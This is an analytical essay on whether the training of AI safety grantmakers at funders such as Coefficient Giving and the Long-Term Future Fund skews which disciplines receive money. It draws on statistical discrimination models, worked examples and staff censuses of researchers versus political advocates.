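# Does the expertise of grantmaking staff decide which disciplines AI safety money reaches?

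## The argument and how AI safety grants are decided

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. The field includes technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, and work on governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that might reduce the danger. Companies and governments fund part of this work. Philanthropy funds much of the rest, and a few organisations direct most of that money. Their grantmakers investigate possible grants and recommend which to fund.

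Critics of these organisations argue that grantmakers fund the fields of their own training because they can judge only those. According to this expertise argument, a funder whose staff come from machine learning, philosophy and research will miss good work in law, economics or political campaigning. By far the best-documented form of the argument concerns researchers and political advocates. In a 2025 census of staff at five funders, the director of an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund counted almost four researchers for each person with a background in advocacy. But researchers and advocates differ more in profession than in discipline, since a policy researcher and a lobbyist may both have degrees in political science. Evidence about advocates therefore bears only indirectly on whether historians or economists lose out to computer scientists.

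### Who gives the money and who decides

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at over $400 million (*Grantmaking for AI safety*, 2026). All donors together gave about $9 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expected Good Ventures alone to give about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). Coefficient also advises dozens of other donors, so its staff's judgement influences grants well beyond those Good Ventures funds.

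The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs several funds, reports that it directed over $50 million in 2025, including money for nuclear weapons policy, and entered 2026 with six AI grantmakers. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that invested early in the AI company Anthropic, gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, describes a team of 14 deploying up to $100 million that year in grants and investments, covering both AI and animal welfare.

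Two funders have relied on people whose main work is elsewhere. One is the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that the fund mainly used part-time managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they wanted to support. The managers are now closing the fund, and a new Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff is taking over much of its role. The old managers will distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which donors choose which evaluators to follow.

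The Survival and Flourishing Fund has outsiders, whom it calls recommenders, evaluate applications. In 2025, twelve of them judged applications for money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the round produced $34.33 million in recommended grants, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Each recommender estimated how much good successive amounts of money would do at each applicant organisation. Tallinn estimated, in the same form, the value of deferring to each recommender. An algorithm combined these estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, part of it for work on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

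Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Counting programme leaders and advisers raised it to perhaps 70 to 90. A billion dollars spread over 30 to 60 people is $17 million to $33 million each, not counting money from smaller funders. Muehlhauser told potential recruits to expect to move more than $30 million in their first year at Coefficient, and plausibly more than $100 million.

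### One application, from form to decision

Passive grantmaking means judging proposals that applicants send in. Suppose a legal scholar wants $300,000 to study how courts could hold AI developers liable for accidents. Until 25 January 2026, she could have applied through Coefficient's public call for work on AI governance.

That call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, listed six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and analysis of how the dangers might unfold. The scholar's field was on the list, but someone whose field was not would have needed an "exceptional" proposal. So the staff's knowledge mattered before anyone applied, because it shaped what they thought to ask for.

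The scholar would first have filled in a short expression of interest, which Coefficient suggested should take no more than an hour. Staff aimed to reply within three weeks and expected to answer most people within one. They looked mainly at whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, whether the applicant had a record of similar work, and whether she showed good strategic judgement. A reader who knows liability law can supply much of what a one-hour form leaves out, but other readers have to rely on the applicant's reputation and on whether the reasoning looks sound to a non-specialist. Coefficient planned to give no feedback on most of these forms, so an applicant would rarely have learned that a reader had misunderstood her idea.

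If the form succeeded, the scholar would have spent another two to six hours on a full proposal, and Coefficient would have assigned an investigator. An investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The investigator questions the applicant about plans, obstacles and budget, and can change the project.

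According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly combine personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, and rely less on calculation than grantmakers in other areas of philanthropy. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, commenting on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, guessed that managers there made explicit estimates for 5 to 20 percent of grants, with each manager deciding individually when to do so. These methods probably suit familiar work best. A funder that has never paid for legal scholarship has no earlier legal grants to compare with a new one, and colleagues with the same training as the investigator can't make up for what the investigator doesn't know. The investigator can consult experts, but someone still has to decide whom to believe when they disagree.

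The investigator then writes up the case for the grant and sends it to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two without hearing from the applicant again. A separate legal entity makes the final payment decision, but over 99.5 percent of the grants that reach it go ahead. In practice, the investigator and a few approvers make the decision, and the approvers know the project largely through the investigator's account.

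Open Philanthropy chose this arrangement deliberately. Helen Toner wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016) that a few decision-makers could act on detailed knowledge that a larger group would never acquire. In 2017 the organisation turned this into a rule for each program officer, the grantmaker responsible for one area of giving. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For at least 90 percent, they had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 percent did not have to meet either condition, but was still subject to basic checks for risk.

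The rule let a program officer fund work that the leadership could not assess, which is what critics want funders to do. But it also made the quality of those decisions depend on what one person knew. Longview instead requires at least two members of its team to regard a grant as exceptional before it goes to donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. A second opinion can catch one person's mistake, but it helps less with unfamiliar fields if both people studied the same things.

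### One grant that staff initiated

In active grantmaking, the funder's staff decide what the field is missing and find or create a group to provide it. 80,000 Hours gives an example from Hazell's time at Coefficient. Hazell had noticed that fellowships and similar training programmes had a good record in AI safety, and thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then a research organisation, was well placed to run one that taught practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's encouragement and a grant from Coefficient persuaded it to go ahead.

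Besides judging proposals, Hazell had to see that practical training was scarce, know which organisation could provide it, and have enough standing to suggest a change of direction. If the gap had been in a field that nobody at Coefficient followed, there would have been no proposal to reject and no record of the missed opportunity. The effects of limited expertise are therefore harder to detect in active grantmaking than in passive grantmaking, and possibly larger.

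The balance is also shifting towards staff seeking out projects themselves. Coefficient's staff already identify most grantees across all the causes it funds, and it closed the governance call in January 2026 to give staff more time to find and fill gaps. Muehlhauser describes the method as identifying a critical gap, recruiting a founder and helping the new project start quickly. He adds that much of its success so far has come from people outside Coefficient's immediate networks, which is evidence against the view that staff fund only their friends. It is weaker evidence about disciplines, because a founder from outside the network still fills a gap that someone inside it noticed. EA Funds argues for open applications in its new fund. It says that starting from the funder's own ideas works for needs someone has already noticed, while open applications turn up projects that nobody thought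 to request. EA Funds was raising money for the fund when it wrote this, but its reasoning is still sound.

### The expertise argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A few dozen people decide most AI safety grants.
2. Most of them have similar training.
3. They can judge work close to that training better than work far from it.
4. They therefore reject unfamiliar work more often than it deserves, or never go looking for it.
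5. The resulting portfolio has a disciplinary skew: some disciplines receive a larger share of the money than the merit of the available work would justify.

The least controversial of these claims is that there are few grantmakers. The later steps need more support. A funder who is worse at judging a field does not always give it less, since ignorance can make a funder too easily impressed as well as too hard to convince. A portfolio made up mostly of machine learning projects does not by itself establish a skew, because the best available projects may be in that field. The same portfolio could also result from donors' restrictions, legal limits on political spending, a shortage of strong applicants in other fields, or a considered judgement that technical research does the most good.

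EA Funds announced that the new Transformative AI Fund would not, for now, support biosecurity or nuclear work except where it overlaps with AI, because EA Funds saw fewer opportunities there and had "limited in-house expertise". This is direct evidence that a lack of expertise can narrow what a funder considers. It is weaker evidence of a skew across the whole field, because EA Funds did not say how much each reason counted, and Longview has grantmaking programmes in both of the areas the fund leaves out.

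Critics tend to conflate three explanations for why staff would treat unfamiliar work badly. Staff may be unable to understand it, they may lack the time to learn about it, or they may prefer people like themselves. Each explanation would call for a different remedy and should produce different evidence.

If grantmakers lack the understanding to judge work outside their own fields, giving them more time won't fix that. We would expect them to fund weak legal scholarship as well as refuse strong work, and to predict the results of grants less accurately than in their own fields. We would also expect decisions to change once someone with the right training joins the staff or advises on a case. *Closing the LTFF* gives this explanation some support. It expresses doubt that a shortage of evaluators' time is the biggest obstacle to spending billions well, and more concern about the field's ability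 to notice underrated considerations. It also describes full-time grantmaking as a poor way to develop deep views.

If the problem is time, staff could judge the work but don't get to it. Some evidence suggests that they can learn unfamiliar subjects. According to 80,000 Hours, Hazell's job involved crash courses in American tort law and in the obstacles to hiring in the European Union. Staff also appear to be short of time. When a commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why several well-known groups still needed money, Muehlhauser answered that some were waiting in a queue that staff had no capacity to clear. Others had new needs that Coefficient could not re-examine every few months, wanted money from other sources, or could use more only in ways that fell below its funding bar, the expected value that a grant must reach. But staff already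 knew these groups. A shortage of time shrinks the whole portfolio, and it changes the mix of disciplines only if unfamiliar proposals take longer to assess or go to the back of the queue.

The test would be whether the share of money going to unfamiliar fields rises when the same grantmakers each have fewer cases. Total workloads can't settle this. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports 211 applications and 34 grants in 2020, compared with 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. The approval rate rose from 16 to 30 percent while applications quadrupled, but the fund was also giving away seven times as much money by then, and the totals don't show how much went to each discipline.

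If the trouble is preference rather than lack of knowledge, staff should favour applicants from their own circles even among proposals they understand equally well. Hiding names and institutions should then change some decisions, and a good report from an outside adviser should make less difference than it would to a grantmaker who merely lacked knowledge. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving advised that applicants familiar with the outlook behind its AI grantmaking would probably do better, though it expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from those of its staff. This advice may reflect a preference for like-minded people, but it may equally reflect the purpose of the call, which excluded AI governance work without major relevance to catastrophic risk. A newcomer who did not know what Coefficient meant by such a risk could easily have written a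 good proposal that fell outside the call's scope.

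## Theory: how unequal judgement produces unequal funding without favouritism

The expertise argument is incomplete without a reason why a grantmaker who judges a field badly would fund too little of it rather than too much. Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s when they asked why employers might treat two equally able groups of workers differently without preferring either. Their answer applies to grantmaking only under certain conditions.

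### From hiring to grants

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) supposes that employers cannot see a worker's skill and rely on something like a test score, which measures skill with some error. A sensible employer adjusts the score towards the average for the worker's group, and adjusts it further if the test is less reliable for that group.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, pointed out that an unreliable test need not lower a group's average pay. The employer underrates the group's strongest members and overrates its weakest. These errors cancel out if she hires everyone, but not if she hires only the people she rates highest. In their extreme example, two groups are equally able, but a test is perfect for one and worthless for the other. Employers who hire only people they expect to be better than average then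 hire half of the first group and nobody from the second.

Aigner and Cain doubted that such theories explain much discrimination in the labour market, and thought that selecting only the top candidates described college admissions better than hiring. Grants look more like admissions, because a project usually needs most of its budget to go ahead, whereas a worker whom employers underrate can offer to start on a lower wage. Aigner and Cain also expected competition to drive out employers who persistently misjudged people, but a foundation doesn't go bankrupt when it overlooks good projects, and it may never find out that it has.

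Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, traced a test's lower reliability for one group to the background of the person judging. As Fang and Moro (2010) describe the model in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, an employer gets more clues about candidates from her own group. The clues are all equally informative, but having more of them lets her tell good candidates from bad ones with greater confidence. When many candidates compete for a few places, those she rates highest mostly come from her own group. As the number of candidates per place grows, the chance that her own group fills every place approaches certainty. Cornell and Welch expected this "screening discrimination" to be most common where quality is important but hard to observe. Both conditions apply to work meant to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe.

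A former machine learning researcher can tell from a machine learning proposal whether the experiment is feasible, whether someone has already run it and whether the computing budget is realistic. The same person can tell far less from a proposal on accident liability.

### A worked example

Suppose the quality of proposals, *q*, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both a familiar and an unfamiliar field. About 16 percent of proposals in each field have a quality above 1. The grantmaker sees *q* plus a random error with mean 0 and variance *s*², where *s* is the noise in her judgement. Her best estimate of a proposal's quality is what she sees divided by 1 + *s*². These estimates have a variance of 1/(1 + *s*²), so the noisier her judgement, the closer her estimates tend to be to the average. She funds a proposal if her estimate clears the funding bar.

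If the noise is 0.5 in the familiar field and 2 in the unfamiliar one, then in Cornell and Welch's terms she has sixteen times as many clues about familiar proposals. Her estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89 in the familiar field and 0.45 in the unfamiliar one, so a bar of 1 is 1.1 standard deviations above the average estimate in the familiar field but 2.2 above it in the unfamiliar one.

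| Funding bar | Share funded, familiar field | Share funded, unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 87% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 13% |
| 1 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.04% |

If both fields send the same number of proposals, the familiar field gets 91 percent of the grants at a bar of 1 and more than 99 percent at a bar of 1.5.

The best proposals in the unfamiliar field lose the most. A proposal with a quality of 2 is in the top 2 or 3 percent. At a bar of 1, the grantmaker would fund it 93 percent of the time in the familiar field and 7 percent of the time in the unfamiliar one. She can tell so little about unfamiliar proposals that most of those that look excellent to her are closer to average, so she is right to mark them down.

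### When the result holds

This result holds only if the bar is above the average proposal. At a bar of −0.5 the order reverses, because the grantmaker then funds anything she has no strong reason to refuse, and she seldom finds such a reason in a noisy reading. *Diversity in the Workplace* (Morgan and Vardy, 2009) similarly finds, in a model of employers who interview candidates one after another, that candidates with noisier signals are under-represented when employers are selective. AI safety funders generally appear to be selective enough. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's approval rates of 16 and 30 percent would put its bar above the average application in the grantmaker model.

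Lowering the funding bar should therefore narrow the gap between the fields, even if the staff learn nothing new. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the familiar field's advantage from tenfold to about twofold. If AI safety funders are lowering their bars as their budgets grow, unfamiliar fields should be receiving a growing share of the money.

The grantmaker must also know that her judgement is noisy and allow for it. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, analysed what happens when people act on noisy scores without adjusting them. In the example, with a bar of 1, their formula gives approval rates of 19 percent in the familiar field and 33 percent in the unfamiliar one. The funded proposals in the unfamiliar field would have an average quality of only 0.5, because many would be approved only because errors raised their scores. A grantmaker could easily make this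 mistake. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) assumes that decision-makers do not know how much noisier their estimates are for one group than for another. The expertise argument therefore works best for grantmakers who are aware of their limits, as EA Funds was when it gave limited expertise as one reason for leaving out biosecurity.

The result also depends on all fields facing the same bar. Some public science funders instead give every field the same success rate, and Adda and Ottaviani (2024) found the reverse for such funders in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*. Researchers who are not at the front of their field don't apply when evaluation is precise, because they know they will lose. More of them apply when it is noisy, and the extra applications bring the field a larger budget. At the European Research Council,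 a one-standard-deviation rise in a field's evaluation noise increased its applications and its share of the budget by 0.4 standard deviations. Unfamiliar fields don't get this protection from a philanthropic funder that compares every proposal with a single bar.

Aigner and Cain considered a further penalty, in which employers who dislike uncertainty mark down estimates they cannot trust. This would widen the gap in the example. They doubted that the penalty was large, partly because a big employer can spread the risk over many hires. A big funder can likewise spread it over many grants.

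### What an adviser adds

Suppose the grantmaker asks an outside adviser who knows the unfamiliar field to judge each proposal. The adviser's judgement has a noise of 1, and the adviser's errors are unrelated to the grantmaker's. The grantmaker combines the two opinions, giving the adviser's four times the weight of her own. At a bar of 1, she now funds about 9 percent of unfamiliar proposals, up from 1.3 percent.

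One way to value this advice is to add up how far the expected quality of each funded proposal exceeds the bar, then divide by the number of proposals received. In the unfamiliar field, this value is 0.002 per proposal without the adviser and 0.031 with the adviser, compared with 0.059 in the familiar field. Good advice therefore recovers about half of the value lost to the grantmaker's ignorance. It can also reduce the number of grants. At a bar of −0.5, the same adviser would cut the approval rate from 87 to 75 percent by exposing weak proposals.

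An adviser with the same training as the grantmaker helps much less. Suppose this adviser's noise is 2, the same as hers. If their errors were independent, averaging their opinions would halve the error variance and raise the approval rate to 4.2 percent. But people who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only a quarter of the variance, and the approval rate rises to 2.3 percent.

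Adding more such advisers soon stops helping. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that sources with related errors provide only as much information as fewer independent ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of advisers provides no more information than two independent ones. A committee of any size drawn from the grantmaker's own circle would therefore fund at most 4.2 percent of the unfamiliar proposals, less than half the rate she reaches with one independent specialist.

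It is harder to say how closely real experts' errors match. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgements in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But experts can also agree because they are all right, so these correlations don't show how much of their error is shared.

The calculation also assumes that the adviser has no stake in the answer. Adda and Ottaviani observe that expert reviewers tend to argue for more money for their own fields. If the adviser overrated every proposal by 0.5 and the grantmaker didn't notice, she would fund about 15 percent of the unfamiliar proposals, a larger share than in the familiar field. She can correct for a bias she knows about, but she needs a record of the adviser's past judgements to learn its size.

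### Pessimism, discouraged applicants and projects nobody proposes

So far the grantmaker has been right about the average quality of each field. Suppose instead that she wrongly believes the average is −0.5 in both. In the familiar field her estimates rest mostly on what she reads, so the approval rate at a bar of 1 falls only from 13 to 11 percent. In the unfamiliar field her prior belief gets 80 percent of the weight, and the rate falls from 1.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The same mistake therefore removes a small share of the grants in the familiar field but nearly all of them in the unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar field really is weaker on average, her lower estimates are correct and its smaller share of grants is not a disciplinary skew, although its best applicants still lose out.

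Mistaken pessimism may cost less to correct than ignorance. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues found that discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs decreased when they gave people accurate information. A funder might get some of the same benefit by commissioning a single review of what a discipline has achieved, without needing an adviser for every proposal.

Applicants also respond to how grantmakers judge them. A 1.3 percent chance of $300,000 may justify spending an hour on a short form, but hardly a year redirecting one's research towards AI safety. In a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz, which Fang and Moro describe, workers invest less in their skills when employers can't see the improvement clearly. With the noise levels used here, people in the unfamiliar field would invest a quarter as much as those in the familiar one. Their proposals would then become worse than those from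 the familiar field, confirming the grantmaker's low opinion.

Noisy judgement can instead increase effort when the prize is large and fixed. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) shows that if effort is equally hard for everyone, candidates whom evaluators judge noisily try harder, and the others are under-represented. If effort is harder for one group and the reward is large enough, that group is under-represented regardless of noise. Effort is probably harder for legal scholars, since they have to learn how AI safety funders think about catastrophic risk before they can write a convincing proposal. The discouraging effect therefore seems more likely for them, though theory alone isn't enough to establish this.

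In active grantmaking, the grantmaker has to think of a project before she can judge it. If she thinks of fifty possible projects in her own field and five in an unfamiliar field, then at the approval rates above, the tenfold gap in approval becomes a hundredfold gap in the number of grants. An adviser who only reads proposals would not supply the forty-five missing ideas. To help with those, the adviser would have to tell staff what the unfamiliar field lacks before they choose their priorities.

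The shortage can also sustain itself. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* notes that fewer past selections from a group leave less data for judging its next candidates. In Morgan and Vardy's model, employers hire more minority workers when firing costs less, which suggests one way out. A funder's equivalent would be a small trial grant that it can easily decline to renew.

### Telling noisy judgement from favouritism

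Favouritism could produce the same approval rates. Suppose the grantmaker understands both fields equally well, with a noise of 0.5, but sets a bar of 1 for her own field and 2 for the other. She again funds 13 percent of proposals in her own field and 1.3 percent in the other. Only the results of the funded projects would distinguish this favouritism from unequal judgement.

| Field and explanation | Share funded | Average quality of funded projects | Standard deviation of their quality |
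|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar field | 13% | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| Unfamiliar field, noisy judgement | 1.3% | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| Unfamiliar field, favouritism | 1.3% | 2.31 | 0.53 |

If noisy judgement is the cause, the few grants in unfamiliar fields should do worse on average than those in familiar fields, and their results should vary more. If favouritism is the cause, only outstanding projects in unfamiliar fields should get funded, so their results should be better and more uniform. Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2023), in *Discrimination in Hiring*, used this contrast to study 48,755 salespeople hired by a large American retailer. Managers were more likely to hire people of their own race, which either explanation would predict. Among black and Hispanic managers and workers, however, same-race hires sold more on average than cross-race hires, and the variance of their sales was 18 percent lower.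 This points to noisy judgement of the other group. Among white and black managers and workers, the differences between same-race and cross-race hires were small, possibly because several causes offset one another.

*Racial Screening on the Big Screen?* (Zhong, Crema and Paserman, 2026) found the pattern that favouritism would produce in data on more than 7,000 films. Films with non-white actors in at least two of the four leading roles earned about 50% more than comparable films, and their revenues varied less. Studios seem to have held these films to a higher standard. But Zhong and colleagues also show that the same pattern would appear if studios merely underestimated such films. Similarly, if a funder's rare grants in law or economics did well, that would be evidence that the funder had set a higher bar for those fields, but it would not show whether the reason was dislike or honest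 pessimism.

This comparison would be hard to carry out for AI safety. Nobody has a measure of a grant's success as clear as sales or box office revenue, and at an approval rate of 1.3 percent, a thousand proposals produce only 13 grants to study. Grantmakers may also give more useful help to projects they understand, which would improve results in familiar fields regardless of why those projects were selected. If a few projects account for most of the good that grants do, the spread of results becomes a poor guide to favouritism. Zhong and colleagues found that favouritism increased the spread instead of reducing it when they replaced the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme successes.

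Changing the information that grantmakers receive would be a sharper test. If noisy judgement is keeping approvals low, adding an independent adviser with a noise of 1 raises the approval rate from 1.3 to 9 percent. If the grantmaker already understands the field and is applying a bar of 2, the same adviser raises it only to 1.4 percent. Sending funders matched fictitious proposals from different disciplines would be less informative, because such experiments can produce false evidence of discrimination in either direction when unseen quality varies more in one group than in another. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2010) addresses this known flaw.

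The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Benson and colleagues note that quotas raise the quality of hires if managers are playing favourites, but lower it if managers cannot tell good candidates from bad. In the worked example, if the grantmaker's judgement did not improve, a quota that raised the unfamiliar field's approval rate to 13 percent would fund projects with an average quality of 0.72, well below the bar of 1. However, *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality* (Weibull, 2021) shows that a quota can lead evaluators to examine a disadvantaged group more carefully, and its members to invest more in their skills.

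The noise values of 0.5 and 2 are illustrations rather than measurements, and the size of the funding gap depends heavily on them. If the noise in the unfamiliar field were 0.75 instead of 2, the grantmaker would fund 11 percent of that field's proposals at a bar of 1, compared with 13 percent in the familiar field, and few people would notice a skew. A funder could estimate the real noise by having people with and without training in a field score the same proposals, and later comparing the scores with what the projects achieved. Measuring disagreement among its own staff would be a poor substitute, because colleagues who share blind spots can agree closely and still be wrong.

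## The professional backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers

The second step of the expertise argument is that most AI safety grantmakers have similar training. Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed attempt to check this in 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that pressed the US Congress to regulate AI. Most of the large AI safety funders had declined to support the group, and it ran out of money that year. Green-Lowe's two censuses of grantmaking staff appear in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post sequence arguing that funders should move money from research to political advocacy. He had a stake in the result, but he sent drafts to the five funders he was writing about, and several pointed out factual errors before he published.

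### Counting researchers and advocates

The first census covered Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Green-Lowe worked from public biographies and LinkedIn profiles. He concentrated on the people who handled AI governance grants where he could identify them. Elsewhere he included everyone who appeared to evaluate grants, which probably brought in some technical specialists who never see an advocacy proposal.

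To count as a political expert, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government after college, including some experience persuading others to adopt a political position. Research on AI policy did not qualify, even at a think tank in Washington. People with about two to four years of advocacy, or with an unclear record, were "close calls" and counted as half an expert. Someone with roughly a year of internships and side projects counted as 15 percent of an expert. People who mainly read and wrote long, abstract documents counted as researchers, whether or not they had worked at a university.

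Green-Lowe found one clear political expert, five close calls, ten people with incidental political experience and 15 researchers. He counted the first three groups as 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 political experts. He also counted each close call and three of the ten people with incidental experience as half a researcher, for a total of 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every political expert.

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all count as researchers here if they write reports for a living. Green-Lowe has degrees in political science and law, but he did not trust himself to judge advocacy tactics alone, so he hired people with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. By his standard, a funder could hire political scientists and still lack the expertise he wants it to have.

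### How far the ratio depends on the weights

The weights are Green-Lowe's own, and other choices are just as defensible. The table applies some of them to the same 31 entries.

| How people count | Political experts | Researchers | Researchers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's weights | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Clear cases only | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Close calls are all researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
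| Incidental experience counts for nothing | 3.5 | 19 | 5.4 |
| Close calls are all political experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| Close calls are all political experts, and incidental experience counts 50% | 11 | 16.5 | 1.5 |

Researchers outnumber political experts in every row, but the ratio varies tenfold. The two groups are nearly equal, at 16 researchers to 15 political experts, only under an unreasonably broad rule that counts anyone with any political experience as an expert. The finding that researchers predominate is therefore fairly secure, but the figure of "almost four to one" is not. The numbers are so small that one additional experienced lobbyist would have cut the ratio from 3.8 to 3.2. Some of the borderline cases were jobs that Longview had not yet filled.

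The definitions required political experts to have years of experience but set no minimum for researchers. Green-Lowe counted a few recent graduates as researchers because most of their experience had been at university. If there were three of them, leaving them out would also lower the ratio to 3.2. In the other direction, most people with incidental political experience count as 15 percent of a political expert and as nothing else, so the 31 entries add up to only 24. The missing seven presumably represent work in business, operations and other fields that are neither research nor advocacy.

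Another problem is that the count gives a part-time manager at the small Long-Term Future Fund the same weight as a program officer at Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder. A ratio weighted by money would mostly describe Open Philanthropy's staff, but Green-Lowe's totals don't separate them from the rest.

### Does the staff ratio explain the funding?

Green-Lowe compared his staff ratio with his earlier estimate that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. For that estimate, he had gone through the websites of relevant organisations and classified employees mainly by job title, splitting managers and support staff between the two groups. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio fell to a little under three when he allowed for researchers who also do some advocacy. He left out his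 own group's ten staff, people working on technical safety, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He shares the underlying list only case by case, so few people can check the figure. It has nevertheless become standard among supporters of advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, repeats the 3.6 ratio without a new count.

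Green-Lowe argued that five funders with about four researchers for every political expert had chosen to fund about three times as much research as advocacy. But the three-to-one figure is a ratio of jobs, not grants. Some of the people counted may work for organisations that these funders don't support, and a researcher and a lobbyist may cost different amounts.

Policy grants are hard to count. *Stop donating to AI safety research* identified only three among 158 grants that Coefficient made for AI in 2025, based on a search for the word "policy". A commenter named five more policy or journalism organisations that had each received over $1 million. The author replied that the main concern was groups free to lobby, which none of the five appeared to be.

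Even if both ratios were exact, their similarity would be weak evidence that one caused the other. About 22 percent of the people working in American AI governance were advocates, so if the funders had recruited from them at random, a staff equivalent to 24 people would have included about 5.2 advocates. Green-Lowe found five. The staff may therefore resemble the grantees without having caused the imbalance. The funders could still be partly responsible for it, because their earlier grants helped determine who could make a living in the field.

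The theory of unequal judgement also does not predict that the two ratios should match, because a proposal's chances depend on how well the person reading it can judge it. If one of a funder's twenty staff were an excellent judge of advocacy, she could read every advocacy proposal and the others' ignorance would do little harm, whereas a funder with no such person might reject nearly all of them. The census would be more informative if it showed which funders had at least one qualified reader and whether that person's opinion influenced decisions.

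A funder's earlier choice of strategy could also explain both whom it hires and what it funds. A funder that considers research the best way to reduce catastrophic risk will hire people who understand research and will also fund a lot of it. The Long-Term Future Fund is a clear example. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* presents its part-time managers' own involvement in AI safety as an advantage. In 2022, *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* criticized the fund for hardly ever supporting new policy projects. It attributed this to the managers' views about the harm such projects might do, not to their backgrounds.

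Green-Lowe argued over several earlier posts that advocacy is plainly a better investment than research. Having found no good strategic reason to prefer research, he concluded that funders' preference for it must be subjective. His conclusion is convincing only to readers who accept the earlier argument. A grantmaker may believe that badly timed lobbying would turn AI safety into a partisan issue. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* acknowledges this standard objection before arguing that AI policy is already partisan. The funders also gave Green-Lowe's group their own reasons for declining to fund it, including a shortage of money for organisations that lobby.

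His explanation also combines a lack of understanding with a preference for people of the same professional background. Hiring a political expert would improve understanding, but it would not remove favouritism, only add someone with different friends and preferences. An example in his own account counts against both parts of the explanation. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had worked at the Center for AI Policy until February 2024 and so knew the work and the people, but still thought political advocacy as a whole was unpromising. This is only one case, but familiarity with a field can clearly lower someone's opinion of it as well as raise it.

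### Experience at other foundations

In the second census, Green-Lowe checked whether staff at the same five funders had ever made grants outside effective altruism, the movement to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Most of these funders grew out of that movement. He found six people with any experience of philanthropy or charities outside it. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, which is mostly a fundraising job. Three had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held roles that seemed unrelated to grantmaking. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a mainstream foundation.

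Green-Lowe's count of zero depends partly on whom he included. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but Green-Lowe left this person out because the job at Longview concerned nuclear weapons, and suggested that the AI team ask them for help. The count is also out of date, because a senior program officer who joined Coefficient Giving in June 2026 to lead its grants for communications about AI had previously funded climate communications at the Waverley Street Foundation.

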